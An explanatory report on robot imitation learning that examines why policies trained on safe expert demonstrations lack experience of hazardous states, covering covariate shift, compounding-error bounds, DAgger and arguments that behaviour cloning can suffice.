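# Why robot policies trained on safe demonstrations lack experience of hazardous states

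## What robot demonstrations record and what they leave out

Imitation learning methods teach a robot a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the expert is usually a human operator but can also be an existing control program. Because the robot has examples to copy, nobody has to write down the right action for every situation, and the robot does not have to find it by trial and error, which can be costly or dangerous around people.

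People who demonstrate a task usually do it well, so their recordings rarely show near-collisions, dropped loads, or people stepping into the robot's way. A robot trained on these recordings can still end up in such a situation, through its own small errors or events around it, and then it has no recorded action to copy. Roboticists disagree about how much this matters and how to fix it.

### How people make demonstrations

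Most of the large collections come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot with a control device. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical setup. The collector moves a hand-held virtual-reality controller and the robot arm follows, while three stereo cameras, one on the arm's wrist, film the scene. The software logs commands 15 times a second. Over a year, fifty collectors produced 76,000 successful demonstrations, or about 350 hours, in 564 scenes. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), from a consortium around the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reports 1,001,552 recordings totaling 2,976 hours, from about 100 humanoid robots whose operators wore either a headset or a motion-capture suit.

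Hand guiding is more direct, because a person leads the arm itself through the motion by hand while sensors in the joints record the path. A scripted expert is a program that performs the task by fixed rules, which works well enough when the programmer knows beforehand where the objects will be. Some datasets combine methods. In RoboSet, one of the datasets with which Khazatsky and colleagues compare their own, scripts produced 70% of the recordings and people produced the rest.

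Every collection method produces a sequence of pairs, each matching an observation (camera images, joint angles, how far the gripper is open) to the action the expert took at that moment, such as a new target position for the gripper. One run of the task from start to finish is called an episode, or trajectory. An observation doesn't capture the full state of the robot and its surroundings. For example, Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain. The pairs also leave out what the expert would have done if the load had begun to slip, because they record only the actions she took.

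### From recordings to a policy

A policy is the learned rule that turns the robot's observations into actions. The plainest way to obtain one is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised-learning problem: given this observation, predict the expert's action. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the average prediction error as small as possible. With squared error, a common choice, the quantity to minimise is

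L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖πθ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where N is the number of recorded pairs, oᵢ and aᵢ are the observation and the action in pair i, and πθ is the policy. The sum runs over recorded pairs and nothing else. Two policies that agree on every one of them get the same score, even if one backs away from an obstacle that no demonstrator ever came near and the other drives into it.

The horizon, T, is the number of decision steps in one run of the task, and it can be in the hundreds. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes a family of robot-control models, uses a cleaned subset of DROID with 74,604 episodes and 17,758,044 frames, or about 238 steps an episode. AgiBot World's episodes typically last around 30 seconds at 30 frames a second, so T is about 900.

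Over those steps a policy visits some states often and others never. Its state distribution records how often:

dπ(s) = (1/T) Σₜ P(sₜ = s), with π in control.

The demonstrator and the policy may visit different distributions of states. Covariate shift is this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters when it runs. A robot's wrong action changes where the robot is, and so changes its next observation, whereas in most supervised learning a wrong prediction has no effect on the next input. Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual result, compounding error, in which a small mistake leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next mistake is likely to be larger, and the policy drifts into states that the demonstrations barely cover. Theorists have bounded how fast the total error can grow with the number of time steps, T.

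Two features of current systems matter here. The first is that many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out wholly or partly without new observations. Khazatsky and colleagues trained theirs to predict 16 steps and executed 8 before running the policy again. At 15 steps a second, the robot acted on old information for just over half a second at a time. The second feature is size. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Pretraining teaches it about a wide range of objects, but Gao and colleagues treat recognising an object and selecting a feasible action as distinct requirements. A VLA may well identify the person beside the arm, but it depends heavily on its robot data to choose what the arm should do.

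### A box and a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a heavy box past a shelf. Operators have demonstrated the move many times, and in every demonstration the box clears the shelf by 10 cm.

Suppose the policy steers the box 3 mm too close to the shelf at one step. At 9.7 cm the camera images hardly differ from the recorded ones, so the policy will probably continue straight ahead, much as an operator would have at 10 cm. The data contain no examples of moving the box away from the shelf, since no operator ever had to. After a few more such errors the clearance is 6 cm, the shelf's edge appears in a part of the image where it never appeared during training, and the policy has less and less relevant data on which to base its predictions. Real operators' paths vary, and a spread of a centimetre or two would teach the policy some small corrections, but not what to do at 2 cm with a heavy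 load in motion.

Action chunks reduce the margin. At DROID's rate, an arm moving at 20 cm a second travels almost 11 cm during an eight-step chunk, which is more than the clearance. If someone reaches for the shelf just after a chunk begins, the policy cannot respond until the chunk ends, and only a separate safety system could stop the arm sooner.

### Why the hazards are missing

The simplest reason demonstrations contain few hazardous states is that skilled operators record them. AgiBot used skilled teleoperators who worked to agreed collection standards. For *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 107,000 successful demonstrations on four kinds of robot, operators took scheduled rests because tired people make errors. Good operators also keep their distance from obstacles. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and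 colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about experts operating mobile robots, and adds that policies that copy them often fail to recover near obstacles, or collide. Cost also discourages hazardous demonstrations. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists wear, damage and safety constraints among the burdens of collecting data on physical robots, and an operator who let a heavy box swing within 2 cm of a shelf to make an instructive recording would risk that damage.

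Skill is not perfect, so some episodes do go wrong, and then the collectors sort them. The big datasets do this in different ways.

In DROID, the collector marks each episode as a success or a failure. About 16,000 episodes, roughly one attempt in six, were marked as failures. Khazatsky and colleagues released them but did not count them towards the size of the dataset or use them to train their own policies. *MolmoAct2* likewise keeps only episodes marked successful. The failures are easy to overlook, and Wu and colleagues list DROID as having no failure data in a comparison of existing datasets.

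RoboMIND's inspectors judged how the robot moved as well as whether it finished the task. They checked the videos frame by frame or in slow motion against eight criteria. Three concern image quality or a failed placement. The other five reject unnecessary contact, jerky movement, a shaking arm, a collision between the gripper and nearby objects before the grasp, and a second grasp attempt after a failed one. Rejecting second attempts is odd from the perspective of this report, because they demonstrate recovery. Wu and colleagues did release about 5,000 failures separately, with their causes. The cases that inspection removed from the main set include a carrot that fell when a gripper opened unexpectedly and a plate that slipped out of its rack.

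AgiBot World, by contrast, kept episodes in which an operator recovered from an error, such as by picking up a dropped object and finishing the task. The team annotated each error with its cause and time. These episodes make up about 1% of the dataset, so perhaps 10,000. That is a lot by the standards of the field, but they include only errors that the operator could fix without resetting the scene. An episode in which a heavy box fell and burst would not qualify.

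Cleaning can also remove safe behaviour that looks like wasted time. *MolmoAct2*'s subset of DROID leaves out idle frames, and AgiBot's team also cut them after a trained policy paused for long stretches at the start of its actions. The motive is sound, but a filter that deletes stillness removes sensible waits along with needless ones, and holding still is often the right response to a person within reach.

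The remaining reason is that people are seldom in the workspace, though the evidence for this is thinner and indirect. DROID's collection protocol lists "teleoperator in camera view" among the common mistakes to prevent. The rule is for image quality rather than safety, but it also keeps at least one person out of the recordings. Wu and colleagues suggest interference from the operator as a likely cause of the slipped plate, and that episode was handled like the other failures. Hand guiding does put a person right beside the arm, but that person is moving it, so the demonstration has no example of the arm making way for somebody.

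The surviving demonstrations can still contain flaws. *Eval-Actions* (2026), a dataset of more than 13,000 episodes for grading how well robots carry out tasks, deliberately includes low-quality successful runs because a run can succeed and still contain retries, jitter or visible signs of collision. Selecting demonstrations by success label therefore keeps some rough handling, particularly where inspection is lighter than RoboMIND's. This rough handling is incidental and nobody has marked it as something to avoid, so behaviour cloning copies it along with the rest of the task.

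Robot datasets have begun to include failures. In September 2026, AGIBOT (2026) released 11,430 more recordings, including 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed autonomous runs by trained policies, as well as episodes in which a human took over. Some groups now stage failures. *WorldLine* (2026), for example, staged slips and collisions to train a simulator. These collections are still much smaller than the earlier AgiBot release, which contains a million demonstrations.

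### Where hazards come from, and when a strange state is a dangerous one

Two hazards in the box example are the box drifting towards the shelf and a person reaching into the box's path. Drift comes from the policy's own errors, as does a load that slips because the gripper closed in the wrong place. A policy that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would cause such hazards no more often than they did. But how often a person arrives does not depend on how well the policy imitates. If people walk past the shelf twenty times a day, even the best-trained robot will meet them that often, and demonstrations from an empty room will not have prepared it for these encounters. AGIBOT's annotators made a similar distinction, labelling 26,493 segments as disturbances and, separately, 5,795 as error states, although a disturbance need not be dangerous.

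Drift and disturbances caused by people can occur together. Somebody might knock the box without breaking anything, but leave the arm in a position from which the policy's own errors cause it to drift further. The distinction still matters for any proposed remedy, because better imitation addresses drift but doesn't change how often people come by and disturb the scene.

An off-course state is any state away from those in the demonstrations, dangerous or not, while a hazardous state is one in which harm is imminent or has begun. If the arm swings the box wide and it passes 40 cm from the shelf over empty floor, the robot is off course but nobody is at risk. If the box starts to slip at exactly 10 cm from the shelf, the state is hazardous, but the camera images may look almost identical to the recorded ones until the box drops. An alarm for unfamiliar images would go off in the harmless case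 but might not in the hazardous one.

*RoboGrade* (2026) is a benchmark of about 2,300 real manipulation episodes from 23 sources. A harmful event occurs in 33.2% of the episodes, but this is not an estimate for ordinary demonstrations because several of the sources exist to collect failures. Of the episodes that fail, 90.7% end in a state judged recoverable, which suggests that the robot could usually continue after a failure if its policy had learned how. A recoverable state can still follow serious harm. For example, a robot may be able to resume its task after its arm has struck a person.

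Researchers hold four competing views on what a policy needs to cope with hazardous states. The first is that an expert must correct the policy in the states its own errors lead to. The second is that ordinary demonstrations suffice if the policy is good enough. The third is that researchers should deliberately disturb the demonstrations so that operators record recoveries, and the fourth is that the policy should learn from failures as well as successes. Proponents of these views disagree about whether more demonstrations of the same kind would reach the missing states, how trained policies act in those states, and whether anyone can gather corrective data without causing the harm it is meant to prevent.

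## The view that a policy must be corrected in the states its own errors reach

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, all then at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for this view. Their remedy for compounding error is to run the policy and have the expert supply the right action in the states it reaches. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, compares this to learning to drive, where the learner has to take the wheel and have somebody correct her mistakes as well as watch a good driver.

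In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the total error of behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell then introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for collecting the corrections missing from the demonstrations, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011).

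### How one slip can cost the rest of the run

The bound is easiest to follow for a robot that chooses from a few actions, such as left, right and straight on. At each step, its policy either chooses the expert's action or makes an error. Let ε be the policy's error rate in the states the expert visits, averaged over the T steps of a run. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total penalty for a run, so J is at most T.

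1. Start the policy and the expert in the same state and expose them to the same chance events. Until the policy first slips, the two runs are identical, so the policy is still in states that the expert visits.
2. Let εₜ be the slip rate at step t on the expert's states. The chance that the first slip comes at step t is at most εₜ. The chance that the runs have parted by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which is at most Tε, because ε is the average of all T rates.
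3. Before the runs part, their costs are equal. Afterwards the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1 a step. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most Tε.
4. A run has T steps, so the total extra cost is at most T × Tε.

This gives J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε. The bound contains T² because the policy can make a mistake at any of T steps, and one mistake can make it perform badly at every step that remains.

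A policy that errs on one step in a thousand (ε = 0.001) would look excellent on held-out demonstrations. But if its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) in a run of T = 500 steps, which lasts 33 seconds at DROID's 15 steps a second.

Now suppose the policy never finds its way back after a slip. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the sum for this case. The first slip comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils the T − t + 1 steps that remain, so the expected number of steps off course is

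Σₜ (T − t + 1) ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ ≈ 107.

A classifier with the same error rate would make half a mistake, on average, over 500 unrelated images. A policy does much worse on longer tasks. Over 900 steps, the typical length of an AgiBot World episode, a policy with this error rate would spend an average of 307 steps off course.

The bound is 0.001 × 500² = 250 steps, more than twice the 107 steps. The smaller figure comes from spreading the slips evenly over the run, but the bound must also hold for a policy that slips at the first step in half of its runs and never slips otherwise. That policy's average slip rate is also 0.001, and it loses an average of 0.5 × 500 = 250 steps. So nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the task or the policy. The bound is also uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T, here one slip in 500 steps, because it is then larger than the number of steps in the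 run, which is the most a policy can lose.

The expected loss of 107 steps assumes that the policy never returns to the demonstrator's states after a slip. If it averaged half a slip per run and returned within 20 steps of each, the expected loss would be about 10 steps. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the task. The bound has no term for how quickly a policy recovers, because a policy with a low error rate on the demonstrator's states could behave in any way elsewhere.

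### DAgger, line by line

DAgger obtains labels in the states that the policy actually reaches. Written out in words, with π* for the expert and π̂ᵢ for the policy learned before round i, the algorithm is:

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Pick any initial policy π̂₁.
3. In each round i, from 1 to N, form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ.
4. Run πᵢ on the task for T steps, once or several times.
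5. Pair every state visited with the action the expert would take there.
6. Add these pairs to D.
7. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D.
8. After the last round, return the policy that performs best in validation.

The mixing parameter β in line 3 is the probability, at each step, that the robot carries out the expert's action instead of the policy's. Ross and colleagues usually set β₁ = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations and π̂₂ is an ordinary behaviour-cloned policy. In later rounds β can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor, for example from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

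The expert's share of control, β, declines gradually because early policies, trained on little data, reach states that a better policy would never visit, and labels there are mostly wasted. But the mixture of expert and policy visits somewhat different states from the policy alone, and the data are supposed to cover the states the policy visits alone. Ross and colleagues bound the gap between the two state distributions by 2Tβᵢ. Since the gap cannot exceed 2, the bound is informative only when β is below 1/T. With T = 500 and β halving each round, β first falls below that threshold in the tenth round. The guarantee requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero.

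In line 5 the expert labels the state but does not take control. Suppose the policy carries the heavy box from 10 cm of clearance to 6 cm. At every step the operator records how she would move the arm, but the arm continues to follow the policy. By 6 cm she is recording movements away from the shelf, so the next policy trains on examples of what to do there. If that policy drifts somewhere else, the operator labels those states in the following round. The box may hit the shelf while the policy is in control, which is harmless in simulation but not on a real robot, and some later versions let a human take over.

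Line 6 keeps the old pairs, so the policy does not lose what it learned from the original demonstrations as corrections accumulate. Line 8 is needed because the guarantee does not imply that the last policy is the best.

### Why at least one of the policies has to be good

Retraining changes which states the policy visits, so the labels might always be one round out of date. A proof from online learning, the study of decisions made in rounds, shows that this cannot go on indefinitely.

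In each round, the learner makes a choice and only then observes its loss. Its regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the single choice that would have been best in hindsight across all rounds. Some methods drive regret towards zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary sets the losses. When the losses have a suitable shape, one such method is to make the choice in each round that would have done best over all previous rounds. Line 7 of DAgger does this by training on the whole of D.

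Suppose the choice in round i is the policy π̂ᵢ, its loss is its error rate on the states it visits when it runs, and β is zero for simplicity. Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds together. Because regret is small, the average error rate of the N policies, each measured on its own states, is at most ε_N plus a small remainder. At least one policy must do no worse than this average, so its error rate on the states it reaches itself is about ε_N or less, which behaviour cloning does not guarantee.

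As Bagnell puts the result, either the pooled states become too hard for any single policy to label well, or one of the policies performs well over the whole horizon. The first can happen because ε_N covers the recoveries from every earlier policy's mistakes as well as the smooth runs. A model that easily copies the demonstrations may therefore have a much higher ε_N than ε.

The proof has other limits. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, or on the order of T² if the robot makes only a few runs per round, which is 250,000 for our 500-step task. This requirement is probably very pessimistic, since Ross and colleagues used only 20 rounds in their kart and Mario video-game tests. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose graph curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Linear predictors with suitable regularisation satisfy this condition,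 but the neural networks in current robots do not. Bagnell thinks the method works well in practice even where the condition fails. The guarantee also covers only some policy in the sequence, or one drawn at random from it, and the last policy may be worse than earlier ones.

### What one wrong action costs

A policy that rarely slips in the states it reaches can still have a high cost, because one slip might be ruinous. Ross and colleagues use u for an upper limit on the extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over afterwards. If Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the run, and a* is the expert's action in s, then Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) must be at most u for every action and every state that the policy can reach.

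The improved bound comes from imagining that the policy hands over to the expert partway through. Let π₁:ₜ be the combination in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then π₁:₀ is the expert alone and π₁:T is the policy alone, so the difference between their costs splits into T pieces:

J(π) − J(expert) = Σₜ [J(π₁:ₜ) − J(π₁:ₜ₋₁)].

Consider one piece. In both combinations the policy controls the first t − 1 steps and the expert controls everything after step t, so they differ only in who acts at step t. If the policy and the expert would choose the same action there, the piece contributes nothing, and if not, it contributes at most u. The chance that they differ is the policy's slip rate at step t, on the states the policy itself has reached. Adding up the pieces gives

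J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Here ε is the slip rate on the policy's own states, which DAgger controls and behaviour cloning does not. With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the policy takes at most 0.5u extra bad steps. If the expert can recover from any mistake within 20 bad steps, u is 20 and the bound is 10. If a mistake can spoil the entire run, u is 500 and the bound is 250, the same as for behaviour cloning.

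DAgger's advantage in this theory depends on u being small, so the guarantee is stronger for gradual drift than for irreversible harm. An operator who takes over when a box is 3 mm too close to the shelf can correct its position in a few steps. But if the policy opens the gripper at shoulder height and the box breaks, the operator cannot undo the damage, and u is as large as the number of steps remaining.

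Later theory has confirmed that recoverability is the condition that matters. Rajaraman and colleagues studied problems with a finite number of states, |S|. They showed that in the worst case, no method can reduce its shortfall relative to the expert below the order of |S|T²/N after N episodes, even if it can query the expert as it goes. Behaviour cloning already achieves that rate when the expert is deterministic. Their proof uses states that never came up in training, where the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action would lead, and where a wrong guess cannot be undone. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports their 2021 follow-up, which found that if one wrong action adds at most μ (their name for u) to the shortfall, DAgger's total shortfall falls to the order of μ|S|T/N. Without that condition, according to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024),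 a version of DAgger still needs no more samples than behaviour cloning. On this theory, querying the expert does not worsen sample efficiency, but it helps only where mistakes can be repaired.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) concludes that growth with T² is unavoidable without further access to the expert when two conditions hold together. The first is that the density ratio, which is how much more often the learned policy visits a state than the demonstrator did, is infinite for some states because the demonstrator never went there. The second is that no policy the learner can represent matches the expert exactly. The box at 2 cm from the shelf satisfies the first condition. It is much less clear whether a large modern network satisfies the second, and Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks are easier than the case these conditions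 describe.

Dylan Foster and others showed in 2024 that the apparent gap between behaviour cloning and interactive methods disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. Starting from this result, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) identify a different benefit of interaction in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* A learner that can query the expert on its own runs only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected reward of each action if the expert finishes the run. This function is sometimes much simpler than the expert's policy, since an expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. They prove that, on the same assumption, no method can succeed from recorded demonstrations alone unless it uses more data as the environment or the expert's policy becomes more complex. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm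 beat both behaviour cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. This supports the first view, though the argument now rests on the limits of the learner's model rather than on long horizons.

### When actions are continuous

A robot arm chooses positions and forces from a continuous range rather than actions from a short list, so aiming even a tenth of a millimetre away from the expert's target counts as a slip. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees n exact samples of a well-behaved function. The learner can predict the function to within an average error of about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of predicting a new value exactly is zero. The slip rate ε is then 1 no matter how much data there is, which makes a bound of T²ε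 useless. The error has to be measured as a distance instead, and what matters is how that distance changes as the robot moves.

Suppose, as in *SegDiff* (2026), that each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor L and then adds a new error. If L is below 1, old errors fade. If L is 1, errors add up, so the deviation grows linearly with time and its total over a run of T steps grows with T². If L is above 1, the deviation grows exponentially. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) derives a similar bound in continuous time, which multiplies the policy's error on the expert's path by an exponentially growing gain.

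For example, suppose the box starts 1 mm off course and the deviation grows by 10% a step, with no new errors. After 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds at DROID's rate, the deviation is 1 mm × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 mm, which is more than the 10 cm of clearance. Halving the initial error to 0.5 mm delays this by only about seven steps, or half a second, so collecting enough demonstrations to double the policy's precision would hardly help. The 10% growth rate is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has shown that an ordinary arm and policy behave this way near a shelf.

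Simchowitz and colleagues show that, surprisingly, this kind of growth can happen in stable systems as well as in unstable ones, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip, where one would expect it. Their definition of stability is demanding. The effect of any disturbance must shrink exponentially with time, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The expert is deterministic, and her actions vary smoothly with the state.

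The result also requires that the learned policy depend only on the current state, that its average action vary smoothly with that state, and that any randomness in it be the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues call a policy with this last property "simply stochastic". Deterministic policies have this property, as do policies that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

Under these conditions, there are tasks where a learner given n demonstrations can imitate the expert with a small error εₙ on the expert's own states, but its error in execution over T steps is at least of the order of 1.05ᵀ × εₙ. Over 100 steps, the multiplier is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner uses the data, so the result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, as long as the learner has only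 the expert's runs. In a simulation of one of these hard systems, the behaviour-cloned policy's error in execution rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system was stable enough to absorb them.

For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues' result holds for any learned policy, including one that has a memory, behaves randomly or changes its action abruptly. In the worst case, the policy's error still grows like 2ᵀ × εₙ until it reaches a constant. The expert in this construction keeps the system perfectly under control, so the demonstrations look faultless. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains that, as a result, no change to the learning algorithm can help in these cases if the distribution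 of demonstrations stays the same.

The unstable result may not apply directly to a robot arm. For a 500-step task, the theorem requires a state described by at least 56 numbers, whereas the positions and velocities of a seven-joint arm come to 14, though objects in the scene add more. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many arms have a fast low-level controller that tracks the commanded position, which makes the combined system stable. This argument applies to an arm moving through free space, but it applies less well to a box that has begun to tip in the gripper, because the controller tracks the hand and not the box.

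VLAs that convert actions into discrete tokens are an intermediate case. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the rounding error from this conversion grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and nearby states lead to similar probabilities of each action. It is not enough that a small change of state produces a small change of action, and they give an example in which the error still grows exponentially.

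### Two systems that look alike in the demonstrations

The idea behind the stable result is that the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it faces. Each system has its own expert, and the two experts act identically along the demonstrated path. They respond in opposite ways to a deviation to one side, but no demonstration contains such a deviation.

With a parameter in the construction set to 0.4, once the policy has copied the demonstrated behaviour, a sideways deviation d becomes (1.4 + a)d at the next step in the first system and (−0.9 + a)d in the second, where a is the strength of the policy's response. The first expert uses a = −1.4 and the second uses a = 0.9, so each removes the deviation in one step. The learner has to choose a without knowing which system she has. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and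 in the second only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets the deviation grow by 15% a step in either system.

Both systems count as stable. When the robot does nothing, a coupling between the sideways direction and the demonstrated one keeps the first system stable. The expert's demonstrated actions cancel that coupling, but the system stays stable because she also corrects sideways deviations. A learner who copies only the demonstrated actions removes the coupling without adding the correction. To complete the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues add a region where the expert's action is hard to learn exactly, so that some sideways error is inevitable.

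The conditions on the policy matter because, close to the path, a smooth policy without memory responds to deviations with a single value of a. A policy with memory could try one response, check whether the deviation shrank, and switch if it did not. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a policy can avoid the problem in this construction if it has memory, randomness that varies by state, or abrupt changes of action. They also show that a learner who knew the dynamics could avoid it.

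Asking an expert for labels would also identify the system. The two experts respond in opposite directions, so one label in an off-course state is enough, while no number of additional runs along the path would suffice. This is probably the clearest illustration of the first view, and it needs only one correction, compared with the hundreds of rounds in DAgger's guarantee.

However, the label doesn't have to come from running the learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Roughly, the expert's states at every step must follow a smooth probability distribution over a solid region, with very little of it near the edge, instead of lying along a thin path. The expert must also keep the system stable, though the system doesn't have to be stable on its own. Both policies must be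 smooth and deterministic, and the error on the demonstrations must already be small. The error in execution is then at most the error on the demonstrations, plus a small allowance for the edge, times a factor proportional to T. Operators who always clear the shelf by about 10 cm don't produce data like this, but they could if they varied their runs.

All of these lower bounds are worst cases, proved on tasks designed to be hard. Ross and Bagnell used an example to show that the quadratic bound is tight, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after one demonstration, because the example assumes a policy with a given slip rate rather than one learned from the data. How often real manipulation resembles the hard tasks is an empirical question.

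### Departure from the expert is not the same as harm

The 39% in the worked example is the chance of leaving the expert's path, and the 107 steps are time spent away from it. Neither figure measures injury or damage, and even a harmless detour over empty floor adds to the time away.

The theory's cost can represent harm only awkwardly. Because each step costs at most 1, an arm that hits someone at step 499 of 500 adds at most 2 to the total, far less than 100 steps of harmless wandering can add. A designer could instead give a collision a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. If a run stops at its first collision, the expected total is then the chance of a collision, and the policy's chance exceeds the expert's by no more than its chance of slipping at least once, which is 39% in the example. The true figure might be 30% or 0.01%, depending on what lies beside the path, which the slip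 rate doesn't measure.

DAgger has the same limitation in training. Ross and Bagnell (2014) observe in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that such methods neither need nor benefit from information about how bad an action's consequences are. An error of 2 cm counts the same beside a person's hand as in open space, so a policy with limited capacity may get the common harmless states right and the rare dangerous ones wrong. Bagnell describes an alternative that replaces the expert's preferred action with an estimate of how hard it would be for her to recover from each possible action. This is closer to what safety requires, but it can take considerably more data and computation.

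The bounds also compare the policy with the expert in the same surroundings, so they do not cover hazards that arise only where the robot later works. DAgger would collect labels for states in which a person reaches for the shelf only if someone happened to reach for it during one of its runs.

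## The view that ordinary demonstrations suffice if the policy is good enough

Supporters of this view accept that ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. They argue that an accurate policy will seldom need to recover, because it will seldom leave the demonstrated states. If the box never drifts from 10 cm of clearance to 6 cm, it does not matter that nobody recorded what to do at 6 cm. Researchers would then do better to improve training, give the policy a longer memory and collect more demonstrations than to gather expert corrections, as in DAgger.

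Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the error of behaviour cloning need not grow with the horizon. Behaviour cloning may therefore work on long tasks under those conditions, even though the T² bound makes such tasks look hopeless.

### Why the error need not grow with the horizon

The argument is simplest when the robot has few possible actions and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let Π be a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Training picks a candidate that matches every action in n recorded runs by the expert. For a given candidate, let q be the probability that its choice differs from the expert's action at least once during a new run by the expert.

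1. A candidate agrees with the expert throughout all n recorded runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn).
2. There are |Π| candidates, so the chance that any candidate with a disagreement chance of q or more survives training is at most |Π|e^(−qn). This equals a small number δ when q = ln(|Π|/δ)/n.
3. The policy's run and the expert's run are identical until the first disagreement. The chance that the policy ever leaves the expert's path in a run of its own is therefore also q.
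4. If no run can cost more than R, leaving the path adds at most R to the cost.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most R × ln(|Π|/δ)/n, a bound that does not include T.

The T² bound is still correct for a given slip rate per step, and a policy whose slip rate is fixed does get worse on longer tasks. The counting argument instead starts from n whole demonstrations that the policy has matched. A 500-step demonstration tests each candidate policy 500 times, so longer tasks also need fewer demonstrations to rule out candidates that slip often.

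Real training rarely matches every recorded action, and many policies assign probabilities to actions. For these cases Foster and colleagues analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which minimises

Σᵢ ln(1/π(aᵢ | sᵢ)),

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Summing these logarithms along a run gives the logarithm of the probability of the entire sequence of actions, so the loss scores whole runs. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

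J(π) − J(expert) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Suppose a failed run receives a penalty of 1, a successful run receives 0, and Π contains a million policies. With δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations limit the extra failure rate to 10 percentage points, whether the task takes 50 steps or 900. If every step can add a penalty of up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, still much more slowly than T².

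Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert during learning cannot improve on this result in general. For any learning method, with or without such queries, there is a problem with two states and two candidate experts in which the expected extra cost is at least on the order of T/n, even though a single wrong action adds at most 1 to the cost.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained policies to imitate experts at controlling a simulated walking figure and playing the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. As the horizon grew, the walker's shortfall relative to its expert hardly changed, and the game player's shrank slightly, perhaps because longer runs supply more recorded actions. The shortfall did grow in a bracket-matching task, but the longer problems there also required a more complex expert.

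### What the theorem requires

Robot policies usually meet one of the conditions because they apply the same learned rule at every step. If a policy could use a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| would grow with T, and the error would again grow with T² for tasks scored at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues found growth with T² because their learner could use a different rule at each step.

The assumption that the expert is deterministic is less plausible for human operators. When the expert's choices are partly random, the error can shrink as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If the policy can be penalised at every step, the number of demonstrations required can then grow with T² in the worst case, where T is the number of steps in the task, with both behaviour cloning and interactive methods.

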